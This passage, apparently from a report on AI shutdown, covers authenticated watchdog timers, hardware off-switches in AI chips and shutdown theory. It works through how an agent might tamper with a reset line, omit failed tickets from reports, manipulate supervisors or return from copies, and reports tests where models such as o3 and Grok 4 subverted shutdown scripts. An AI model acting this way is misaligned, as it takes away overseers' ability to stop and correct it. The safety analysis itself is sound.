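CIDER's boot code calls the first function just before handing control to the device's ordinary software. The call latches, so no software can undo or repeat it until the next reset. Otherwise, a program could restart the timer with a T of a hundred years, or with its own key as K so that it could sign its own tickets. None of the three functions cancels the timer, so even a program with full control of the device has no command to stop it.

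The untrusted software has to fetch the tickets. It gets a nonce from the timer, sends the hub a signed request that identifies the device and its software, and passes the ticket from the hub to the timer. It can't forge the hub's signature, and it can't reuse an old ticket, because that ticket contains an old nonce. If the software doesn't fetch a new ticket in time, the device resets.

No existing microcontroller had such a timer, so Xu and colleagues built one from a separate chip that costs less than $3 in bulk. They estimate that simpler parts could bring the cost below $1. The control code is about 200 lines long, and the cryptographic library that checks signatures adds 3,600. Once a second, the code subtracts one from a counter. When the counter reaches zero, the chip drives a pin that connects to the main board's reset pin. Only that wire and two serial wires link the timer to the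 main board, so an attacker on the main board has very few ways to interfere with the timer.

Like a PC's reset button, this timer has to act to cause a reset, so a broken reset wire or a hung timer chip can go unnoticed. A designer could instead hold the main board in reset unless the timer actively drives a signal to release it, so that a broken wire would stop the machine. With the original wiring, the operator should occasionally let the timer run out to check that the reset works.

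### How long a refused machine keeps running

Suppose the hub issues 60-minute tickets, and the support-ticket server requests one whenever 30 minutes remain. Each renewal takes the timer from 30 minutes to 90. If the operator tells the hub to stop issuing tickets, the server keeps running for between 30 minutes, when the order comes just before a renewal, and 90 minutes, when it comes just after one. The average is 60 minutes if orders come at random times.

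A network failure is harmless as long as it ends before the timer does. The worst time for one to begin is when the server is about to request a ticket and has 30 minutes left, so a failure of up to 30 minutes never stops the server. (Fetching a ticket took about 0.6 seconds on average in the researchers' tests, so the connection has to return very slightly earlier.)

For tickets of D minutes that the server requests when R minutes remain:

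Longest run after a refusal = R + D

Longest harmless network failure = R

Shorter tickets narrow the gap between how long a server can run after being refused a ticket and how long a network failure it can survive. With five-minute tickets, the refused server would stop within 35 minutes and could still survive a 30-minute failure. Even fetching a ticket every minute slowed the researchers' benchmark programs by less than 1% on average. But the first time can't be shorter than the second, because a refusal and a broken network have the same effect on the timer. If a company wants its server to survive a day without a connection, a refused agent may also run for a day.

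The 90-minute limit also depends on the server requesting a ticket only when 30 minutes remain, and the agent may control the timing of these requests. CIDER's timer adds each ticket to the time left, so a program that requested ten in a row could gain 600 minutes. The limit therefore holds only if the issuer caps the total outstanding time.

The hub can enforce the cap without trusting anything the server reports. It records the latest time the server could still be running and moves that time 60 minutes later whenever it issues a ticket. It refuses any ticket that would put the recorded time more than 90 minutes in the future. The cap also covers tickets the program has saved but not yet used.

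The initial timeout T also counts towards the total. Xu and colleagues illustrate T with a value of one day, but that would let the agent run for a day after every approved start. To stay within the limit in this example, T must be at most 90 minutes.

A stored boot ticket extends the limit because it lets software that has been refused permission run again after one more reset. If T is 60 minutes, the agent could run for 90 minutes, restart with its boot ticket and run for another 60. The server would then take up to 150 minutes to stop, plus the start-up time.

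### Deciding when to refuse

The hub has to decide whether to renew a ticket, and the timer only enforces that decision. CIDER's hub checks the device's identity and the digest of its software, and an unaltered support agent passes both checks. If the hub renews tickets automatically, the agent runs until a person or a monitoring program intervenes, just as it would with a reset button. The scheme still helps if someone blocks the stop signal, but not if nobody notices the problem.

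One remedy is to give the hub more information. In the system that Röckl and colleagues built for virtual machines, each ticket request includes data about what the virtual machine is currently doing. The customer's hub can then refuse a ticket because of the software's behaviour, even if its files are unchanged. This check is only as good as the hub's ability to recognise bad behaviour, which is hard to do with a learned agent.

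Another remedy is to require a person to approve each ticket. If the escalator in Somerville had needed an attendant's regular approval, it would have stopped when the attendant wasn't paying attention. But someone who has approved hundreds of tickets without incident will probably start approving them without looking.

A refusal also gives the agent notice of the reset. The software can see how much time is left, which Xu and colleagues consider an advantage because a device can save its work or put its surroundings into a safe state first. But an agent that its operators no longer trust could use that time to send emails or copy files to other machines, whereas a reset signal gives it seconds at most.

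Using both is therefore best. The operator first withdraws permission at the hub, then immediately resets the server or forces it off. If the signal gets through, the agent stops within seconds and gated boot keeps it from restarting. If the signal fails, the timer stops the agent within 90 minutes. The order matters because a server that resets before the hub has withdrawn permission may start the agent again.

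### Lazarus and timers that pause

A separate timer chip makes little sense for a device that is itself a cheap microcontroller. *The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) describes Lazarus, a successor to CIDER that needs no extra hardware. It runs the timer as software inside TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that separates trusted code from other programs on the chip.

The timer relies on the chip's ordinary watchdog, which can usually wait no more than a few minutes. Shortly before the watchdog runs out, it raises an interrupt. The trusted code then subtracts one from a counter and services the watchdog if the result is not negative. With a counter that starts at ten, a one-minute watchdog can time out after about ten minutes. If the trusted code crashes, nothing services the watchdog and the chip resets, so this failure at least causes a stop.

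Lazarus also blocks requests for the chip's low-power modes, because the watchdog's clock stops in some of them. Its designers worried that an attacker could put a device to sleep permanently to prevent its recovery. For an operator who wants to stop an agent, the danger is that a device denied further permission to run could sleep for a month and wake up with its remaining time intact. A timer on a separate chip avoids the problem if it has its own clock and power.

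### When recovery fails

In *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus*, Al Atiiq and Gehrmann (2024) show that both systems need certain conditions to recover a device, and that an attacker can upset those conditions. Xu and colleagues had claimed that CIDER recovers devices unconditionally, and Huber and colleagues had claimed the same for Lazarus. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann tested Lazarus, whose code is public, with a router that altered messages between the device and the hub. The hub could no longer verify the device's requests, so the device reset every hour and did almost no useful work in between. A flaw in the device's operating system that keeps the network connection from starting could have the same result.

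The designers of both systems assumed that nobody could block communication for long. Xu and colleagues cite figures from the security company Symantec for late 2015, when fewer than 1% of network-flooding attacks lasted more than 24 hours. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann reply that a device such as a pacemaker could not tolerate an interruption of that length.

Their redesign adds two start-up modes to Lazarus. After the device fails to get a ticket, it restarts in a checking mode, which runs separately from the main application. If the checking code can get a ticket, the application is probably at fault and the hub can send an update. If it can't, the network is probably at fault, and the device switches to a minimal application called MIN_APP. MIN_APP does the device's essential work without renewing the timer and checks from time to time whether the hub is reachable again.

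The redesign raised availability under network attack from 1.66%, or about one minute in every hour, to 99.95%. The 99.95% figure counts time in MIN_APP as uptime. A version of the paper reprinted in Al Atiiq's (2025) dissertation, *Principles and Solutions for Improved Availability and Code Vulnerability Detection*, counts time in the checking mode instead. In both versions, the device counts as available even when it does only part of its normal work or none of it.

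The findings look quite different to an operator who wants to stop a machine:

| Finding | If the aim is to stop the machine | If the aim is to keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| Altered messages lead to hourly resets | Acceptable, if the boot code refuses the agent each time | The device is almost useless |
| A software flaw cuts the device off from the hub | Acceptable, if the timer and boot code still work | The hub cannot repair the device |
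| The hub can't tell a network fault from a software fault | Makes little difference | Operators don't know what to fix |
| A boot ticket postpones the next check by the hub | Delays the stop | Speeds up normal starts |
| MIN_APP runs without tickets | Defeats the stop if MIN_APP includes the agent | Provides most of the improvement |

MIN_APP is the most important of these for stopping an agent. If it included the support agent, the agent could run without permission for as long as it could disrupt the network. A safe version for the support-ticket server might show customers a fixed page with a telephone number. If MIN_APP leaves out the agent, the redesign is useful for stopping an agent too, because a company is more likely to keep a permission scheme switched on if a network fault doesn't take down the whole service.

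Al Atiiq and Gehrmann also propose abolishing boot tickets. Each deferral ticket would instead specify whether the device should contact the hub at its next start. Otherwise, the device would check its software against an ordinary signed certificate. This suits cooperative software, but an unwanted agent could withhold a ticket that calls for contact, and the agent's certificate would still be valid.

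### Off-switches inside AI chips

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building a permission requirement into AI accelerator chips. The main purpose is to prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, even by thieves who can examine them in a laboratory. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection, so the chip has to stop unless it receives permission to continue.

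The design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. To get permission, a block generates a nonce, and an outside authoriser returns a signed licence for that nonce. The block then increases its usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops performing its operation.

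A block needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would therefore take up about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100, which has 80 billion transistors. To use the chip without a licence, someone would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once.

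The circuits can't be updated after manufacture, so a weakness in the signature method would affect every chip that relies on it. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block, including one that uses no cryptography. That block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence must contain 50 that the block chooses at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret. About 25 of the next 50 bits would still be unknown, leaving roughly 34 million (2²⁵) combinations. At one guess per second, trying them all would take about a year.

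The allowance in Petrie's design starts at zero, so the design has no equivalent of the boot ticket, and a chip that is refused permission can do nothing after a power cycle. But the allowance measures operations rather than time, so an idle chip keeps its permission. A refusal therefore limits how much more computing the chip can do but doesn't set a deadline. An operator who needs a deadline can cut the power, which wipes out the remaining allowance.

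Petrie's earlier design, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), lacks this property. It relies on firmware and existing security hardware, so manufacturers could introduce it sooner. The chip checks non-volatile storage for unused licences when it starts, and ideally it holds several so that its work isn't interrupted. If the issuer refused to grant more, the chip could keep running until it had used them all, so the issuer would again have to cap the total.

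Some proposals would also let an unlicensed chip keep running slowly. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want regulators or a treaty body to be able to pause AI development by withholding licences, after which chips would shut down or slow down severely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for reduced capacity. Slower chips could make a large training run impractical, but the support agent might just take longer to answer each ticket. A licence can stop an agent only if the chip shuts down completely without it.

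A licence for a chip covers every model that runs on it, so withholding the licence to stop one agent also stops every customer's work on that chip. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular model weights. Until then, a company that wants to stop one agent on a shared machine would do better with gated boot and a timer on the server.

These chip designs are also much further from use than a timer on a circuit board. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate the technological readiness of controls built into chips as "low", which means they lack working prototypes. They rate data-centre controls, which include kill switches for chips, as "high". Petrie acknowledges that new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace older chips, and that the leading chip designers would have to cooperate.

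### Switches as targets

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, opposes building remote shutdown controls into them. According to Fortune (2025), China's internet regulator summoned the company on 31 July 2025 over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely. Crouse's *NVIDIA Takes Firm Stance Against Kill Switches & Backdoors in AI Chips* reported that some US lawmakers were meanwhile pushing for tracking features in exported chips. On 5 August, NVIDIA published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors and argued that they never should.

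Reber calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and says they create single points of failure. NVIDIA's processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so anyone who gained control of a universal switch could do enormous damage. Reber cites the Clipper Chip as an example. The US National Security Agency introduced this encryption chip in 1993 to give the government a way to decrypt users' messages, and researchers found fundamental flaws in the system.

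The comparison with the Clipper Chip is only partly convincing. That chip was meant to give the government access to private data, whereas a licence check doesn't need to read the user's data. In the main design, Petrie's blocks store only a public key, so the chip holds no secret to steal. But the blocks must send out about ten kilobytes of nonces, which Petrie concedes could worry the owner of a data centre that is deliberately disconnected from the internet.

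Reber objects in particular to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but accepts optional software features that the user controls. If a company fits an authenticated watchdog timer to its own server and keeps the signing key, the timer is closer to what Reber accepts. The company's hub still becomes a target, since anyone who disables it can stop the company's servers, but the damage is limited to that company. Servers with management controllers already carry a similar risk. The case against a key that a regulator or manufacturer holds for everyone's chips is much stronger.

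Petrie's thousands of blocks make it hard to run a chip without permission, but they only partly answer the objection because they all depend on the same authoriser for permission to continue. Someone who stole the signing keys could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable them all. Petrie proposes keeping the keys in secure hardware, storing encrypted backups in different places and using separate keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from a theft to one batch.

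Petrie also suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence. This helps against theft but can make it easier to block licences. If any k of n parties can issue a licence, a thief has to compromise k of them, while a saboteur has to disable n − k + 1. With five parties and a threshold of three, both numbers are three. If all five must agree, a thief has to compromise all of them, but any one party can stop every chip by refusing.

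To deal with network failures, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, which would leave time to deliver new ones by satellite or on a physical storage device. As with the support-ticket server, the trade-off is that a chip able to run for several days without contact can keep running that long after a new licence is refused, unless someone can reach it and cut the power.

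## Does a reset line work on a system that learns?

A reset stops a processor running a learned agent just as it stops one running any other program. But training may lead the agent to act, before any reset, in ways that keep people from asserting the line or keep the signal from reaching the processor, and the reset line can't prevent either.

For some systems this doesn't matter. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. MuZero almost certainly has no information about the people who could shut it down and no means of stopping them, so whether it shuts down depends only on them. Thornley contrasts it with an imaginary agent called Robot, which has a goal, knows about its off-switch and can disable it. Whether Robot shuts down also depends on its goal. The support-ticket agent is closer to Robot, since it has a command line and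 reads email that might mention plans to replace it.

Writers on this subject often say that an agent "wants" or "prefers" an outcome. They mean that it reliably chooses that outcome when it can, and make no claim about feelings.

### When interference is worth the cost

Suppose the agent can interfere with its reset line, for example by changing the management controller's settings. Four numbers describe its position:

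- c, the cost of interfering
- s, the probability that the interference succeeds, so that a press has no effect
- p, the probability that the operator will press the button
- V, the value to the agent of continuing to run, in the same units as c

A stop is worth zero. If the agent leaves the line alone, it keeps running with probability 1 − p, which gives an expected value of (1 − p)V. If it interferes, it also keeps running when the operator presses and the interference works, so its expected value is (1 − p + sp)V − c. The second figure is larger when:

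s·p·V > c

With s = 0.5, p = 0.2, V = 10 and c = 0.6, leaving the line alone is worth 8 and interfering is worth 8.4, so the agent interferes. If the other values stayed the same, the agent would leave the line alone with s below 0.3, p below 0.12, V below 6 or c above 1.

An alarm can also reverse it. If the attempt alerts the operator and raises the probability of a press from 0.2 to more than 0.28, interfering is worth less than 8. Monitoring the controller's settings can therefore deter an agent from changing them, even if the monitoring can't block the change.

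If the agent cannot reach the line, s is zero, and giving up 0.6 for no gain is never worthwhile. But the agent may still be able to influence p, because the operator decides whether to press based on reports, logs and conversations, some of which the agent writes. If it can lower p from 0.2 to 0.05 by leaving failed tickets out of its daily report, its expected value rises from 8 to 9.5, so the omission is worthwhile if the agent gives up less than 1.5 to make it.

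The agent could also arrange to come back after a shutdown. If it comes back after half of the presses and then gets the full V, it gains as much as it would by tampering successfully half the time. Meeting the condition on writable state removes this gain on the stopped machine, but the agent could still return from copies on other machines.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) similarly divides the power to override an agent into the capacity to intervene and the propensity to do so. Clark argues that lowering the propensity benefits an agent with almost any goal, as long as the agent sees no corrective value in being overruled. A goal of promoting human welfare rules out killing the people it is meant to benefit, but it may still allow the agent to manipulate the few who supervise it. Clark also notes that the agent gains less from making intervention rarer when it is already unlikely. An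 agent that gives its operators little reason to press the button therefore gains little by influencing them.

### Safe interruptibility

An agent can learn to avoid a shutdown button without calculating anything about it. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and interruptions can change what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The expected reward for fetching a box falls to 0.5, which gives the robot an incentive to stay indoors, even though its designers still consider fetching more important.

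Their solution makes an interruption act on the robot's behaviour and not on its surroundings. When the signal arrives, the robot temporarily follows a different policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as driving itself back inside. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- I(h), a number from 0 to 1 that determines whether to interrupt after the history h
- π_INT, the policy the agent follows during an interruption
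- θ_t, an upper limit at time t on the probability that an interruption takes effect

If π is the base policy, which the agent follows when nobody interrupts, the probability that it takes action a is:

θ_t·I(h)·π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θ_t·I(h))·π(a|h)

A base policy is safely interruptible if, for every rule for when to interrupt (I) and every policy the agent follows while interrupted (π_INT), the probability that an interruption takes effect (θ_t) can rise towards 1 along some sequence that still lets the base policy become optimal for the original task. However often people interrupt such an agent, it ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

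Q-learning, a common learning method, meets this definition, but a close relative called Sarsa does not. Both keep a table of values Q(x, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in state x. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target. In the targets below, r is the reward just received, x′ is the next state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less:

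- Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(x′, a′), using the best available next action
- Sarsa: r + γ·Q(x′, a′), using the next action the agent actually takes

An interruption changes which action the agent takes, but not which action is best. Orseau and Armstrong show how this affects learning in a world with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to the second state for a reward of 1. The second state also gives a reward of 1, but an interruption there forces an action that earns nothing. Staying in the first state forever is worth 1.8. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if they take effect at least half the time. Sarsa learns the lower value and settles in the first state, where it isn't interrupted. Q-learning learns the value of 2 and keeps moving to the second state.

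A small change fixes Sarsa. During an interruption, the modified version updates its table using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

The proofs for both methods rely on strong assumptions. The world must have a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, the rewards must be bounded, and the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must also never stop trying every action in every state, while exploring less and less often. θ_t starts below 1 because interruptions that always worked could keep the agent from ever exploring some states.

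The proofs allow the schedule θ_t = 1 − 1/log t. After a million steps, an agent on this schedule would still ignore the signal at about 7% of the steps where it should obey. A signal that lasts several steps would almost certainly get through, but a safety engineer would not accept a 7% failure rate for a single press.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment. They left open whether it extends to policy search, a family of methods that adjust the policy directly instead of learning a table of values. Developers commonly train language models with such methods, so the guarantee does not cover the support-ticket agent.

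A hardware reset also differs from the interruptions in the theory because it comes from outside the agent. I and θ are part of the agent, so an agent that could rewrite its own code could remove them. A reset line is harder to remove, but its effects look like part of the environment. Q-learning disregards forced actions but still learns from what the environment does. If the record of a session shows that the rewards stopped after a certain action, Q-learning treats this as a consequence of the action, just as the warehouse robot treats being carried inside as a consequence of going out.

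### How past resets reach the agent

Weights and stored experience are both writable and survive a reset, so past resets can shape the agent's later behaviour through either one.

The weights change only when someone trains the model again. Suppose the company retrains its support agent every month on logs of its work and scores each session by the number of tickets resolved. Sessions that a reset cut short get low scores, so training discourages whatever the agent was doing before the reset. If operators reset the server whenever they noticed the agent sending improper refunds, the agent might learn to stop sending them. It might also learn to send them where operators are less likely to look, which would improve its score just as much.

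Leaving the interrupted sessions out of the training data isn't a reliable solution because, as Orseau and Armstrong warn, this is also likely to introduce a bias. Operators mostly stop sessions that are going badly, so the remaining sessions would make the agent's riskier habits look better than they are.

Resets can affect learning even if they carry no penalty. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers gave game-playing agents a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Death only returned the agents to the start of the game, but they learned to avoid it because the start had become too familiar to earn them much reward.

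An agent's notes can change its behaviour without any training. If the agent writes "server restarted after my message to the finance team, two tasks lost", it can read this at the start of its next session. In the decision example, this note gives it evidence about p, and a record of a failed attempt to change the controller's settings would give it evidence about s. An agent with fixed weights and no notes starts each session with the same estimates, no matter how often the operators reset it.

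The evidence can also come from other agents. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out that agents learning side by side may learn from each other's interruptions. They propose a different definition of safe interruptibility because the original doesn't extend naturally to several learners. For example, if ten support agents share a folder of notes, resetting one can influence all ten.

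A company can limit these channels by keeping its record of resets where only investigators can read it, and by deciding how to score interrupted sessions before it trains on them. It can't close them completely, because a gap in a mailbox's timestamps also reveals a reset. It also may not want to, because a press usually means something went wrong, which is useful information for an agent that aims to do what the operator wants.

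### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study an agent that treats a press as information. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure whether U is positive or negative. It can act at once and bypass the off-switch, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can press the switch or let the action go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff:

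| Robot's choice | Human would press | Human would not press |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If the human knows U and chooses rationally, waiting has an expected value of 8, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

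This changes the decision example, which assumed that running is worth V = 10 whether or not the operator presses. The formula should use the value of running when the operator presses. Here that value is −20, so s·p·V is −2, and interference would make the agent worse off even if it had no other downside.

The result depends on the human's judgement. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whatever the value of U, waiting is worth 8 − 12e. Once e exceeds one third, acting at once is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off-switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of waiting:

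Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is its slope, which is steeper when the human's choice follows U more closely. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if presses were random, like lightning strikes. The first is what it gains by learning from them. A robot that is certain about U has σ² = 0, so it gains nothing from waiting and loses whenever the human makes a mistake.

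Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. The model also covers only one decision, and a press is the robot's only source of information about U. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

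The human in this game knows everything the robot knows, which is unlikely for someone supervising an agent that handles thousands of tickets. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove that assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on only one version of the user's operating system. The assistant knows which version the code needs, and only the user knows which version the computer has. The payoffs from running the code are:

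| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always waits for permission, the pair can average at most 1. If it runs the version 1.0 code without asking and waits only with the version 2.0 code, they average 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user whose interests it shares.

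Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the user more information makes the assistant defer less often. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without making the outcome worse. This gives operators a reason to require an agent's full logs, not just its own summary.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley does not assume that the agent shares its operator's interests. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that meets three requirements:

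1. It shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

A reset line can handle the first requirement, that the agent shuts down when the shutdown button is pressed, because a circuit does it instead of the agent. The agent must still meet the second requirement, that it doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button. Thornley proves three theorems about how this conflicts with the third requirement, that the agent otherwise pursues its goals competently.

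The first theorem concerns an agent that can change the probability of a press without giving anything up (c = 0 in the decision example). The agent tries to prevent a press if it prefers that the button stays unpressed, and tries to cause one if it prefers a press. The theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, prefers better chances of a better outcome, and does not mind manipulating the button as such.

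According to the second theorem, an agent that is selective enough to be useful will rarely be neutral about the button. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long life and always prefers more facts in a life of the same length. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one. This assumes complete preferences, meaning that when the agent has no preference between two outcomes, slightly improving either one makes the agent prefer it.

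The third theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to prevent a shutdown. An agent patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next step will also give up 50 now to prevent a shutdown that would deprive it of those 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up to prevent shutdown, but patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

Designers could train the agent to dislike manipulating the button, which amounts to raising c. Thornley doubts they could be confident that the training had worked. The agent could hide its behaviour, mislead or threaten the operators, get other agents to help, or build a decoy button, and training it not to use some of these methods might not stop it from using others. Most of these methods would also work against a reset line that the agent cannot reach, because they affect whether someone presses the real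 button rather than what the button does.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request would give an agent evidence that continuing is dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would mind ignoring it. Thorstad argues that to establish that an agent about to cause an existential catastrophe would be hard to shut down, one would also have to show that agents will be badly mistaken about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, even after an emphatic warning.

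This is a fair criticism of the theorem's scope, but it does not help an operator much. Whether the agent treats a request as evidence depends on how training turned out, and the operator is most likely to press the button when they have reason to think training went wrong.

### Training an agent to be neutral

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is an agent without complete preferences. It has preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. Under some further conditions, the agent acts as if it cannot affect the probability of a shutdown at any moment. In the decision example, s·p·V would drop out of its calculation, leaving the 0.6 as a pure loss. Thornley presents this as a third line of defence, in case training fails to make an agent do what people want or reliably avoid resisting shutdown.

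In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents on small grids where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. The agent earns less reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length, so it learns to choose the length at random. On grids they had not seen in training, the agents collected about 75% of the coins available in a run of the length they chose. They scored 0.75 to 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means an even split between two lengths. A language model that answered written versions of the puzzles scored 1.0 and 0.96 on these two measures.

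Stored experience can also undermine this training, which requires that agents can't observe or remember how long they chose to run in earlier rounds. An agent with notes from those rounds could alternate between short and long runs and earn the full reward without becoming neutral between them.

Thorstad points out that a neutral agent presses the delay button only half the time, even if pressing it would let the agent collect far more coins, so there is no limit to how many coins it can miss out on. Cullen and colleagues accept that this makes their measure of usefulness differ from the ordinary meaning of the word.

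Conitzer explores the more radical option of making shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work its second. The agent would run in a deliberately weak sandbox, and any ability dangerous enough to worry its designers would also let it break out and reach a shutdown button. V is then negative, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. But it does have a reason to cause one, which violates Thornley's second requirement. Conitzer worries that it might do so harmfully, for example by creating other AI systems to make sure it stays off.

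### How much do the agent's motives matter?

There are two views about whether to focus on the hardware stop or on the agent's motives. One is that a good enough stop makes the motives much less important, as they are for MuZero. The other is that no external stop can replace an agent that does not resist shutdown, because a capable agent will find some way around the stop. The decision example roughly tests both views. In the table, influencing the operator means lowering p from 0.2 to 0.05.

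| Change to the example | Does tampering pay? | Does influencing the operator pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes, at a cost below 1.5 |
| The agent cannot reach the line (s = 0) | No | Yes, at a cost below 1.5 |
| A timer resets the machine whatever the operator thinks (p = 1) | Yes, if s is above 0.06 | No |
| The agent expects the operator to press only when running is harmful (V = −20) | No | No |
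| The agent ignores its own effect on shutdown | No | No |

Treating shutdown as a hardware reset helps prevent tampering but does not protect the operator's judgement. Conitzer notes that a human-controlled shutdown works only if people can tell when to use it and then do so, and they may be tempted to keep an agent that is earning them money. Monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports makes p harder to influence. Resetting on a fixed schedule removes the operator's decision but gives the agent a stronger reason to tamper. If a reset is certain, tampering is worthwhile for the agent even with a 7% chance of success, compared with more than 30% in the original example. The certainty also gives the agent more reason to prepare its return.

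The second view does best in the table, but only because the last two rows assume that training worked. Even then, an agent that shares the operator's interests may bypass the switch when it has information the operator lacks, as in the file-deletion example. A willing agent also can't help if its software has hung, as the Clementine spacecraft's did.

Each approach also affects how good the other needs to be. In the example, the hardware doesn't have to be perfect, because tampering is no longer worthwhile for the agent once s falls below 0.3. But that threshold depends on V. If continued running were worth 1,000 to the agent instead of 10, s would have to be below 0.003. A company can estimate s by testing its controllers and wiring, but it has no comparable way to measure V. Designers should therefore build the line as if V were very large, and treat training against resistance as a second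 safeguard whose strength they don't know. *ShutdownMod* (2026) provides some evidence about that strength by adding shutdown requests to recordings of agents at work and observing what the agents do.

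## Have AI systems interfered with their own shutdown?

In controlled tests, several language models have interfered with software that was about to shut them down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task.

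### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

As Thorstad describes the task, the model had a list of maths problems to solve and ran a command to get each one. Partway through, it received a message that the next use of the command would run a shutdown script. Schlatter and colleagues counted a trial as resistance if the model still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of trials.

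Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. The trials with an instruction to allow shutdown are more informative. When the instruction was in the user's prompt, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Clarifying that Grok 4 should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67%. Adding that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered it to 2%.

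Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. Developers put standing instructions there and generally intend them to outrank what the user writes. The highest rate of interference despite an explicit instruction was 97% (95% confidence interval 96–98%). This is well above Grok 4's 72%, so it probably comes from trials that used the system prompt. A company would naturally put such an instruction in its support agent's system prompt, where it seems to be less effective.

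Thorstad warns against reading too much into these results. The tests used only one kind of task, which was harmless, and most of the resistance that persisted under clearer instructions came from one of the 13 models. These are good reasons not to use the results to predict how a model would behave if it were about to cause a catastrophe, which is Thorstad's subject. But the results matter to someone designing a stop, because some models do use their access to a shutdown mechanism to interfere with it.

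### The red button and the robot dog

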